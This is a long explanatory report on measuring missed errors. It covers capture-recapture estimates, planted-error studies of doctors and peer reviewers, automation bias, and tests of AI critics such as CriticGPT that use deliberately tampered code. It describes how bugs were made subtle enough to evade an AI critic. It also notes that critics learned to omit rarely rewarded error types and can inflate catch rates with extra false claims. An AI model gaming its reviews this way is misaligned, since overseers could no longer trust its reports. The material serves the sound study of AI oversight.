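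Petersson, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most studies of the method in software had tested estimators, and that a majority of these recommended the jackknife estimator for the Mh model. They called for more experience from real projects. The choice of estimator is therefore fairly well settled, at least for teams of four or more people, but there is much less evidence about whether using one improves organisations' decisions.

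### Shared blind spots in AI review

Two reviewers may miss the same errors because the errors are hard to spot, because the reviewers learned from the same material, or because one saw the other's answers.

Suppose an AI critic lists 20 errors in a report. A person reads the list, agrees with 18 of them and finds two more. The capture-recapture formula estimates the total number of errors as 20 × 20 / 18, or about 22. The AI and the person have found 22 different errors between them, so the estimate implies that none remain. This estimate is unreliable because the person read the AI's list first, which made the overlap large. To use capture-recapture, the person has to finish reviewing before seeing any of the AI's comments.

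Two AI reviewers can share blind spots even if neither sees the other's work. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code and text. The model that had written them then reviewed them twice in fresh sessions, and the two reviews together found 42.7% of the errors, or about 64. Both sessions found about 52% of the errors that either of two such sessions found. Putting these averages into the two-reviewer formula gives an estimated total of roughly 70 errors, so an organisation using it would think about seven remained when there were actually 86.

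Replacing one of the two reviews with a review by another company's model raised the share of errors found to 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than having that other model review the work twice, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more accurate models made more similar errors. If that also holds for reviewing, better AI reviewers could make the overlap method less reliable.

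Natural errors show a similar pattern. For *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 open-source projects had fixed over 18 months, then had AI agents search the code from before the fixes. The best agent found 20.8% of these bugs. A panel of AI judges confirmed about 85% of all the agents' findings as real bugs, so most findings outside the collection were real too.

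However, the agents and maintainers tended to find different bugs. Wrong calculations and comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes, while incomplete handling of inputs made up 8% of the agents' findings and 18% of the maintainers' fixes. Even within the same type of bug, repeated runs of one model typically overlapped with each other 6.3 times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. An estimate based on the overlap between two such runs would therefore mostly cover the kinds of bug that AI agents notice.

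Capture-recapture also assumes that there is a fixed number of errors to find, but that number can be hard to define with AI reviewers. When Paina and colleagues raised one model's reasoning effort from the lowest setting they tested to the highest, its findings rose from 2,027 to 6,636, while the share that matched the maintainers' fixes stayed at about 7%. An AI reviewer may keep finding small faults indefinitely, so the organiser should decide before the review how serious an error must be to count.

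Running more models can still leave flaws undetected. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested AI systems on 95 known security flaws. Four passes by the strongest model found 65, while one pass by each of the four leading models found about 68. All 40 runs by ten models together found 84. No run found the other 11, so they would not have affected any estimate based on overlap between runs.

Planted errors have an advantage here because the organiser can count the ones everybody misses. If a person and an AI critic both miss the same eight of 20 planted omissions, the organiser will know, even if the two agree about everything else. But this only works if the organiser plants the kind of error that both of them miss. Briand and colleagues note an objection by Musa and colleagues that planted errors are much easier to find than natural ones. If so, the estimate of remaining errors will be too low even when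 a team plants many errors.

### Deciding whether to review again

Reviewers can use these estimates to check whether they met a target set before the review, such as finding 70% of the errors. In the example with 25 errors found and an estimated total of 29.5, they seem to have found about 85%, so the report would pass.

El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated the decision to pass a document or inspect it again, using two inspectors and 30 errors. A wrong estimate can still lead to the right decision. If the inspectors find 20 of the 30 errors and the formula gives a total of 24, they seem to have found 83% when they have found 67%. With a target of 57%, the document should pass either way. Chapman's estimator was the best of those tested for making this decision, and it usually did better than passing every document without another inspection. But it often led to the right decision less than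 70% of the time.

The estimation method did worst when many errors were hard to find. In one simulated case, 20 of the 30 errors were hard to find, and inspectors found about 41% of the 30 on average. The median estimate was 53% too low. The inspectors should nearly always have inspected the document again, but the estimate led to the right decision in only 19 of 1,000 simulated inspections.

A high estimate of the remaining errors is therefore more useful than a low one. If two reviewers find few of the same errors, the estimate is high, and there is good reason to review the work again, provided the organiser has removed duplicates and false alarms. If their findings are nearly identical, the estimate is low, but they may have found everything or only the easy errors. A low estimate from two reviewers should never be the reason for skipping a review the organisation would otherwise have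 done.

The jackknife deserves more weight when at least four people have reviewed the work separately. Few organisations will assign four people to an ordinary report just to get an estimate, but some already have that many review safety documents or major designs. To use the jackknife, they need only record who found each error before the reviewers meet.

Mills's method suits an organisation that reviews a lot of similar work and has found enough natural errors to know roughly what kinds occur. The organisation should make a separate estimate for each kind of error and for serious errors. McConnell's 367 remaining errors might be mostly misaligned buttons or might include 30 crashes, and the right decision would be different in each case. The upper confidence limit matters more than the central estimate when a missed error could hurt someone.

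Even a correct estimate doesn't show that repeating the same review is worthwhile. In the report with 20 easy and 20 hard errors, about 16 remain after two reviewers. A third reviewer with the same abilities would find about two of them. Changing the method would be better, for example by checking the report against its sources line by line or giving it to a specialist.

For software already in use, the number of remaining defects may matter less than how often users will encounter one. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) estimates this by dividing the number of defects encountered exactly once by the total number of encounters with defects. If users have encountered defects 200 times and six defects have appeared only once, the chance that the next encounter will involve an undiscovered defect is about 3%. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the average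 estimate was 29% and the true figure was 28%. Bug reports usually don't record how many people encountered a defect, so a company would have to start counting encounters before using this method.

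## How many planted errors people catch in code, reports and medical reads

In published experiments, people have caught from about a seventh to more than nine-tenths of the errors that researchers gave them. The lowest rate comes from Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, and the highest from a senior radiologist who proofread reports. The tasks, errors and scoring differed too much for an average to be meaningful. Comparisons within a single experiment are more useful because they can show what made an error easier or harder to catch.

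### Doctors who edit AI drafts

Hunter and colleagues' email drill is hypothetical, but Biro and colleagues ran a similar simulation, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and had them edit the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a misspelled medication name, outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination, a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

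In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, and the average physician missed about two-thirds of them. Only one physician corrected all four. The more dangerous errors were no easier to catch, as 15 physicians missed the ketoacidosis. That reply would have been reasonable advice for a child with a stomach bug, so physicians had to work out the diagnosis from the parent's message to spot the error.

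Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each flawed draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. An organisation that took edits as a sign of careful reading would have given those physicians credit for a failed check.

The physicians' impressions were no better a guide. Of the 20 physicians, 19 had sent at least one draft with an error, but in a survey afterwards 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

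These results come from only four errors and 20 physicians. If seven of 20 physicians catch an error, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 18% to 57%. No physicians in the experiment answered the messages without AI drafts, so the results don't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis on their own. Biro and colleagues suggest that the sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. That is plausible, but they couldn't test it because they gave every physician the same mix of sound and flawed drafts.

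### Wrong suggestions on medical images

Radiologists sort mammograms into standard categories, called BI-RADS, which are used to decide the patient's next step. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists do this with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

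When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the group sizes as 11, 11 and five. Weighted by group size, overall accuracy with wrong suggestions was about 27%.

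The fall from 80% to 20% reflects both the harm done by bad advice and, presumably, the help given by good advice. The two effects can't be separated because the radiologists never read the same images without any suggestion. If an inexperienced radiologist would have been right 60% of the time alone, good advice raised accuracy by 20 points and bad advice lowered it by 40. Sánchez adds that the readings had no consequences for patients and that 12 errors in 40 is far more than radiologists would see from a system in clinical use.

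Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, fixed the first of these problems by having every radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with AI and once without. Nine radiologists looked at 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels that can burst. The AI was commercial software that marks suspicious places.

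The wrong marks in this study were the software's own mistakes, not planted ones. The researchers searched a clinic's records for scans on which the software had marked something that wasn't an aneurysm, and chose ten of them, along with ten scans on which all its marks were correct. Two senior neuroradiologists provided the answer key and agreed on all 20 scans. Only one patient had also had the more invasive examination that doctors treat as the gold standard.

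The radiologists didn't know how the study worked, and the researchers first showed them five correct examples to build their trust. The study then compared how they read places where the software had wrongly marked an aneurysm, with and without the marks. Without them, the three inexperienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings. With them, they were certain in seven, and they recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of nine. The moderately experienced readers were certain in 18 of 30 readings without the marks and 14 with them, a change that could be due to chance. The very experienced readers were certain in 19 both times.

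The software also helped the beginners a lot. They found 69% of the real aneurysms on their own and all of them with AI. Average reading time across all nine radiologists fell from 179 seconds to 136 with AI. A test that covered only the software's mistakes would have made the software seem purely harmful.

Even without AI, the readers were sure about the wrongly marked places only about 60% of the time. The software had wrongly marked loops and small branches that look like aneurysms, so people found them difficult too. Readers would probably have caught a much higher share of false marks planted at random spots. Some readers may also have acted on marks they didn't believe. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it, so a recommendation for another scan doesn't prove the AI had misled the reader.

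Software can also mislead a reader by failing to mark an abnormality. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study in which Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham tracked the eye movements of ten mammography readers. The readers read 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. The AI missed the cancer in 14 of the cases and wrongly marked 14 normal ones.

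The readers' median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their gaze also settled on those images slightly less often. But they did better with AI on the normal mammograms with false marks, correctly clearing 39% compared with 21% without it. This is the opposite of what happened to the inexperienced readers of brain scans.

One possible reason is that the mammography system gave each mark a suspicion score out of 100, and low scores may have reassured readers. On one normal mammogram, the marks scored 35, 35 and 10, and the number of readers who wrongly flagged something fell from six without AI to two with it. Everyone read without AI first, so practice might explain some of the improvement, but it would hardly explain why they found fewer cancers.

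### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, whereas Dratsch's radiologists had little choice about seeing the AI's suggestion. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

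The physicians given sound advice chose the right diagnosis first in 91% of cases, compared with 76% for those given partly flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the group given flawed advice was right in about 62% of the altered ones. That group also scored lower on diagnostic reasoning, at 73% compared with 85%.

About 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The rest never saw the errors, so the trial measured the effect of offering bad advice. The effect on those who read it was probably larger. As in the mammography experiment, the trial compared bad advice with good advice. Sánchez points out that the trial can't show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it.

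In another experiment, with 223 healthcare professionals, wrong AI recommendations pushed diagnostic accuracy well below the no-advice baseline, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education.

### People who set out to find errors

Catch rates have been much higher when finding errors was the whole job. In an experiment by Gertz and colleagues, six radiologists proofread 200 radiology reports. The researchers had inserted 150 errors into half of the reports, at most three per report, including omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right (RSNA, *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, 2024).

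*Potential of GPT-4 for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024) found that two senior radiologists caught an average of 89% of the planted errors. The two attending physicians averaged 80%, as did the two residents. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, caught 83%. It took 3.5 seconds per report, while the fastest radiologist averaged 25 seconds.

The nine-point gap between the senior radiologists and the others may reflect one excellent proofreader rather than seniority, because there were only two people at each level. One senior caught 142 errors. The two seniors averaged 134, so the other must have caught 126, or 84%.

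The radiologists also met errors far more often than they would at work. Half of the reports they read contained at least one error, while *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual error rate in radiology reports at 3% to 5%. Someone who finds an error every few minutes is constantly reminded to keep looking.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, ran a similar test with natural errors that radiologists at a hospital in Wenzhou had made and later corrected. Eight people read 100 reports with errors and 100 without. Two of them were senior radiologists, two were junior radiologists, two were doctors from other specialties, and two weren't doctors at all. Because everyone read the same reports, the experiment shows how much professional knowledge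 matters:

| Readers | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 78% | 0% |
| Junior radiologists | 80% | 1% |
| Other doctors | 66% | 13% |
| People who weren't doctors | 38% | 17% |

The readers who caught fewer errors also raised more false alarms, so they were worse at telling sound reports from flawed ones, not simply more reluctant to flag errors.

Experts can also miss most planted errors. In a 2008 experiment, researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each of three clinical trial reports and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. On average, they found 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors, or 29% to 33%, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on academic publishing. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly a quarter found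 one or none.

The reviewers differed in ability. If they had all had the same 29% chance of finding each error, the standard deviation of their scores would have been about 1.4 errors. The actual standard deviation was 1.9 for the paper with the lowest average score, which suggests that roughly half of the variance came from real differences between reviewers.

A 29% catch rate is less alarming for a journal than for a hospital. An editor who receives several reviews may need only one to mention a single fatal flaw, but if a doctor corrects three of the four errors in a message, the patient still receives a message with an error in it.

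Journals have seldom repeated this kind of test. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of 22 randomised trials, found only two that used manuscripts with added errors. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes a later use of the method for training. The researchers added ten errors to each of five published papers, some of which broke the rules on what such reports must include.

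### Which differences have an explanation

The table below sets the main experiments side by side. A dash means that the sources named above don't give the detail.

| Task and readers | Share with errors | Time | Warned? | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit AI replies to patients (20 physicians) | 4 of 18 drafts | — | — | Error corrected before sending | About 33% |
| Categorise mammograms with a supposed AI (27 radiologists) | 12 of 40 images | — | No, and the first ten suggestions were correct | Right category despite a wrong suggestion | 20% to 46%, rising with experience |
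| Look for aneurysms with AI marks (9 radiologists) | 10 of 20 scans | 136 seconds per scan on average | No, and five correct examples came first | Certain that a false mark was not an aneurysm | 23% to 63%, rising with experience |
| Read mammograms with AI marks (10 readers) | 28 of 60 cases | Median of 25 to 34 seconds, depending on the number of marks | — | Found a cancer that the AI had missed | 39%, compared with 71% alone |
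| Diagnose written cases (44 physicians) | 3 of 6 cases for half the group | 75 minutes for six | Had taken a course on evaluating AI output | Right first diagnosis, all six cases | 76%, compared with 91% with sound advice |
| Proofread radiology reports (6 radiologists) | 100 of 200 reports | 25 seconds per report for the fastest | Yes | Planted error found | 80% to 89% |
| Proofread radiology reports (8 people) | 100 of 200 reports | — | Yes | Natural error found | 38% to 80%, by profession |
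| Review trial reports for a journal (418 to 522 reviewers) | Every paper, nine major errors each | — | — | Major error named | 29% to 33% |

Expertise explains some of these differences. Radiologists catch more errors in radiology reports than other doctors do, and other doctors catch more than people without medical training. Each group had only two readers, but all of them read the same reports, and differences that large are hard to attribute to chance. Seniority among radiologists seems to matter much less for proofreading. Senior radiologists did nine points better than residents in one experiment and two points worse than their juniors in the other.

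Experience seems to matter more when an AI has already given an answer. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about mammograms more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, and false marks on brain scans hardly affected them. Perhaps experienced readers form an opinion quickly and can stick to it when the AI disagrees. But the experienced groups had only five and three people, who may have differed from the beginners in other ways.

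Detection rates also depend on the type of error, even when the same people read the same reports. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, radiologists caught around 90% of errors about location, such as writing left for right, but only 72% to 75% of omissions. These averages hide large differences between individuals. One junior radiologist caught 88% of the omissions and the other caught 56%.

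AI models may miss different errors than people do. Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, made four versions of each of 256 radiology reports, each with a different type of error. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, caught between 72% and 85% of unsuitable recommendations, depending on the type of scan, but only 34% to 48% of physically impossible findings, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain. The researchers expected any radiologist to recognise that error immediately, although they didn't test any. If they are right, an organiser who used a model to rank errors by how hard they are for people to catch could get the order badly wrong.

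The brain-scan study, the eye-tracking study and the one with 223 professionals all compared people's work with and without AI. Biro's experiment with patient messages had no such comparison. Its physicians caught about a third of the errors, close to the rate for the *BMJ* reviewers, who worked without AI. The physicians may well have trusted the drafts too much, but the low catch rate alone doesn't prove it.

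None of these experiments can explain why radiologists caught 80% or more of the errors in one study while primary care physicians caught about a third in another. The radiologists knew that they were looking for errors, and half of their reports contained some, compared with 22% of the physicians' drafts. The radiologists only had to proofread, while the physicians had to answer patients. Many of the errors in the radiology reports were visible in the text, such as misspellings, while two of the four errors in the drafts required the physicians to recognise an emergency. Any of these differences, or the difference in profession, could account for the gap.

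To test one explanation, researchers need to change one thing at a time. For example, they could measure the effect of a warning by randomly splitting physicians into two groups, giving both the same 18 drafts, and telling only one group that some drafts contained errors. Comparing existing studies is a poor substitute. The teaching experts who worked with Dong and colleagues knew that the AI could be wrong, but nobody knows how many altered scores they would have caught if they hadn't been told.

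The table doesn't include code. Anthropic's testers approved or refused single commands, which is quite different from reading a program, and OpenAI's contractors searched tampered code to help test AI critics. Rates from radiology are a poor substitute for an engineering team, because programmers can check code by running it, an option radiologists don't have with a report.

### Why no single human catch rate follows

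Even if every experiment had used the same people and errors, the rates would depend on what the researchers counted. Suppose a report contains three errors and a proofreader has an 80% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one is 99%, and the chance of finding all three is 51%. For the same proofreader, researchers could report 99% if they counted reports flagged, 80% if they counted errors found, or 51% if they counted reports fully corrected.

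The threshold for counting a catch has a similar effect. In the brain-scan study, the inexperienced readers' 23% includes only readings in which they were certain there was no aneurysm. It excludes readings in which they thought an aneurysm unlikely, even though they had also resisted the AI to some extent. Dratsch and colleagues required the exact category, so a radiologist who rejected the wrong suggestion but chose another wrong category scored the same as one who accepted it.

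Researchers also choose which errors to plant, so Biro's four errors, Gertz's 150 and the nine in each of the *BMJ* papers are not random samples of the mistakes that occur in messages, reports and trials. Planting a few more spelling mistakes or missed emergencies would have changed the catch rate, even with the same reviewers.

An organisation that plans its own test therefore has no reliable figure to start from. It can assume a catch rate of 50%, because that is the rate at which a test needs the most errors for a given precision. Estimating it to within ten percentage points either way takes about 96 errors:

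n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

If the true rate turns out to be 30% or 80%, the estimate will be slightly more precise than planned.

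## Using planted bugs to test AI critics and the people they assist

Reviewers who miss this many errors might do better with an AI critic that reads the work first and lists its flaws. Before relying on one, an organisation needs to know how good the critic's comments are and whether people make better decisions after reading them. Planted errors can help test both, but most published tests evaluate only the critic.

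### Why free-form criticism is hard to grade

Checking a critic's comments, like checking a human reviewer's flags, doesn't show what the critic missed. Free-form comments are also hard to score. Suppose two of a critic's five comments on a program are right, two are petty and one is false. Two programmers might rate that critique quite differently, because people disagree about how to weigh petty comments against good catches.

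The total number of flaws in a scientific paper is usually unknown, so *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review papers, uses the pool of valid flaws that reviewers raised as the total. It reports that one AI reviewer found 64% of the critical flaws in the pool, compared with 31% for human reviews. The pool omits flaws that nobody raised, so both figures are probably too high.

Agreement between critics doesn't prove that a flaw is real either. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents unanimously endorsed a reported security flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, even though some of them had been assigned to argue against it. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

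In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI asked people to find as many faults as they could in short summaries of longer texts. Some worked alone, while others saw eight model-written criticisms that they could adopt or edit. The assisted group found about 50% more faults, but they might simply have been accepting bad criticisms. The researchers solved this problem with planted flaws.

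Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted and made hard to detect. The writer described the flaw and later checked whether other people's criticisms covered it. Assisted people found the flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted people. Each figure has a standard error of five points, so the 95% interval for the 18-point improvement runs from about 4 to 32 points. The assisted people took only slightly longer.

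The writers also judged whether each of the other criticisms was valid. They accepted 71% of those made with assistance and 73% of those made without. But the assisted people made more criticisms, so they also made more invalid ones, about 0.4 per summary compared with 0.2 without assistance.

### How OpenAI's contractors tampered with code

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues used planted errors to both train and test a critic (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that commented on code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, so whenever a rater overlooked a bug, the training rewarded ChatGPT for writing it.

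Most of CriticGPT's training data came from a procedure that the researchers called tampering:

1. A contractor edited code that ChatGPT had written and inserted one or more subtle bugs.
2. The contractor described each bug as if they had caught it in code review.
3. The contractor ran an existing AI critic on the code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
4. The same contractor ranked four critiques of the altered code. AI critics had written three of them, and the fourth consisted of the contractor's own descriptions.

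OpenAI did not strictly enforce the third step, but the step still made the bugs noticeably subtler. It also excluded many bugs that the critic would always have caught, so a catch rate on the test set is weak evidence of how well the critic catches ordinary bugs. Litvak's psychology benchmark has the same limitation.

The contractors tended to overrate their own descriptions, which independent raters scored lower. Occasionally a contractor thought an AI critique was better than their own. An organisation that copies the procedure should therefore have someone else do the ranking, at least when testing a critic rather than just training one.

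OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict how people would rate a critique, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly. To check that tampering hadn't left an obvious trace, OpenAI also trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, and larger ones did better. Training such a classifier is an easy way to check for signs of planting, though a large model may succeed simply because it has found the bug.

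### What a known bug does for the judges

Contractors rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it described the known bug, whether it missed any other clear and severe problem, whether it contained a petty complaint or an invented problem, and how good it was overall.

The evaluators agreed most about whether a critique described the known bug. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the critiques were of ordinary code that people had rated poorly. Agreement improved significantly when the code contained an inserted bug and the evaluators had a description of it.

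This agreement seems to have mattered for training too. McAleese and colleagues trained some critics only on code that nobody had tampered with. These critics did so badly in automated tests that the researchers never had human judges evaluate them. The researchers suspect the noisier ratings were the cause.

Even when a bug is known, someone still has to decide whether the critique's other comments are true, and contractors agreed less about those. Longer critiques caught more of the known bugs but also contained more false and petty claims, so a critic can raise its catch rate just by writing more. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of AI systems that check code, therefore gives a false-positive rate beside every catch rate. It also notes that the results for CriticGPT are mostly preferences between critiques, which are harder to interpret than the share of bugs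 found.

### CriticGPT and the paid reviewers

The researchers tested CriticGPT on code with bugs that contractors had inserted, and on code with ChatGPT's own bugs, which a person had already noticed while rating its answers.

The human reviewers compared with CriticGPT were contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. They could run the code and look things up, but both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs.

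McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons for the gap. The most important is that people wrote fewer comments. They also sometimes didn't know the software library involved, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. Part of the gap may therefore come from how much people bothered to write down. The researchers acknowledge that better human reviewers surely exist, but they consider these contractors representative of the experienced ones OpenAI used.

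Judges preferred AI critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, but preferred CriticGPT's only 63% of the time on natural bugs that people had already detected. The natural bugs are bound to favour human critics because they exclude every bug that people missed, and the inserted bugs may favour the AI because people deliberately made them hard to notice. Neither result shows how the two would compare on all of ChatGPT's bugs.

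The researchers then gave contractors a review form prefilled with CriticGPT's comments. Contractors could keep, edit or delete these comments and add their own. They often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, but less often added new ones. Judges found these reviews substantially more comprehensive than reviews by people working alone, and preferred them 60% of the time (95% interval about 56% to 65%), where 50% would mean no difference.

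OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) summarises this result by saying that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The 60% is how often a second person, comparing the two written reviews, judged the one written with CriticGPT to be better, not how often people with CriticGPT caught more bugs.

Assisted contractors caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone. Their reviews contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's, but more than reviews by people working alone. People therefore contributed mainly by removing some of CriticGPT's bad comments. OpenAI acknowledges that its trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about a problem that CriticGPT had invented.

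The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate check, second raters who saw no critiques lowered the rating by a similar amount for only 6% of "flawless" answers. This result is weaker than it looks because the first group contained only answers that CriticGPT had faulted. Nobody knew which of those were really flawed, so a false but persuasive critique would have counted as a success.

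### What training on planted bugs left out

The inserted bugs differed in type from the ones people had detected, and they were more severe on average and harder for people to catch. When the researchers compared scores on the two sets, they found that CriticGPT had learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A critic gets little reward for mentioning a type of error that contractors seldom plant, so it may learn to leave that type out.

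Training on planted bugs still helped with natural ones overall. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training, CriticGPT found more of the problems in code with detected bugs and made fewer false claims. Generating several longer critiques and keeping the best one improved results on both sets. Planted bugs are therefore still worth using, though the lost error types are a reason to test more widely.

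A team could run into the same problem without training anything. If it tries ten sets of instructions for a critic and keeps the one that catches the most planted errors, it is favoring instructions suited to the kinds of error it planted. It should reserve some types of planted error for the final test, which should also include natural errors from its own work.

### Whether the critic has found the right flaw

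A critic can reject flawed work for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets that let researchers check for this. Each contains long answers to difficult questions, some correct and some flawed, with experts' notes on what is wrong.

The researchers obtained the flaws differently for each subject. For medicine, they used GPT-4's mistakes on exam questions. For science, GPT-4 drafted a flawed solution, and a specialist then tried to make the error subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access. The specialists changed 165 of the 198 drafts, so GPT-4's attempts were seldom good enough. For code, GPT-4 inserted bugs into programs, and the researchers confirmed them with test cases.

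They then asked AI models to say whether each answer was flawed and to identify the error. Some models were about equally good at the first task but differed widely on the second. GPT-4o, for instance, judged the science solutions about as well as some stronger models but was worse at identifying their errors. A test that recorded only "correct" or "flawed" would not have shown this difference.

In the coding dataset, correct verdicts often came with bad explanations. GPT-4 wrote one argument for and one against each of 648 programs, and programmers found problems with half (323) of the arguments that reached the right conclusion. In the 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues), the best of the newer models identified the fault in 40% of arguments that were right for the wrong reason, compared with 26% for a human programmer. People disagreed so much about these arguments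 that some of the low scores may reflect an unclear answer key.

A perfect score may be out of reach even when the flaw is known. The best model named the first error in 69% of the flawed science solutions. When the researchers also gave a model the correct solution, it agreed with the specialist on the location of the first error only 79% of the time, so the 69% is better than it seems.

On the medical questions, the best model identified the error in 80% of the flawed answers and a single clinician in 34%. This gap may not hold for medical advice in general, because the questions came from American exams and most of the clinicians were British. For 97 of the original 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer. The researchers excluded these from the results, but the remaining questions were still hard for doctors.

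### How many comments it takes to find an error

*FLAWS* limits how much a critic can write. The researchers took 623 machine-learning papers, had an AI model list each paper's main claims, and asked it to alter the text so that a claim no longer held. They discarded any error that a fresh copy of the same model could find. That left only 39% of the errors made by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7% of those made by GPT-5. After some further losses, they kept one error per paper in each model's set, which gave the benchmark its 713 pairs.

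Each critic could return up to ten passages, most suspicious first. *FLAWS* reports that GPT-5 did best. The planted error was in its first choice 9% of the time, in its first three 19%, and in its first ten 39%. These three figures are more useful than a single score, because a person with time to check only three passages can see how often they would miss the error.

In *FLAWS*, GPT-5 returned about 8.5 passages per paper, so a person using the critic's help would read roughly 22 for each planted error found. Some of the other passages might contain real mistakes from the original papers, but the number is unknown because *FLAWS* has no clean versions and nobody checked those passages.

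Human experts checked 58 of the planted errors and rejected only one. They also agreed fairly well on whether a critic had found an error, disagreeing in 11% of 285 cases. These checks support the ranking of critics, but they don't support using 39% as a forecast for real papers, because the filtering had removed most of the easier errors.

The November 2026 audit of AI peer reviewers did include clean copies. The researchers made three flawed copies of each of 30 papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. Each flawed copy normally had one error in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a more general kind. Each type of error was subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. A subtle citation error, for example, slightly misquoted a value, while a blatant one reversed the cited paper's conclusion. This gave 357 errors in total without putting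 many into any one copy.

The results by type show why a total can mislead. These are the shares of errors that three of the twelve systems caught in the astrophysics papers, according to *Auditing AI peer reviewers*:

| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Claude Code with detailed instructions | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
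| Skepthical, the researchers' own system | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |

The first two systems have the same total, but Claude Code was better with numbers and GPT-5.5 with general errors. Someone using either would still have to check the citations. Skepthical did better on citations because it always retrieves the cited papers. Claude Code could have done so, but according to the logs it never did. Skepthical did not have this advantage on the machine-learning papers, perhaps because the models had already been trained on that literature.

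A critic's score depends on its set-up as well as its model. With the same model and tools, detailed instructions raised Claude Code's catch rate from 29% to 61% on astrophysics and from 34% to 73% on machine learning. An organisation that rewrites its critic's instructions should therefore test it again.

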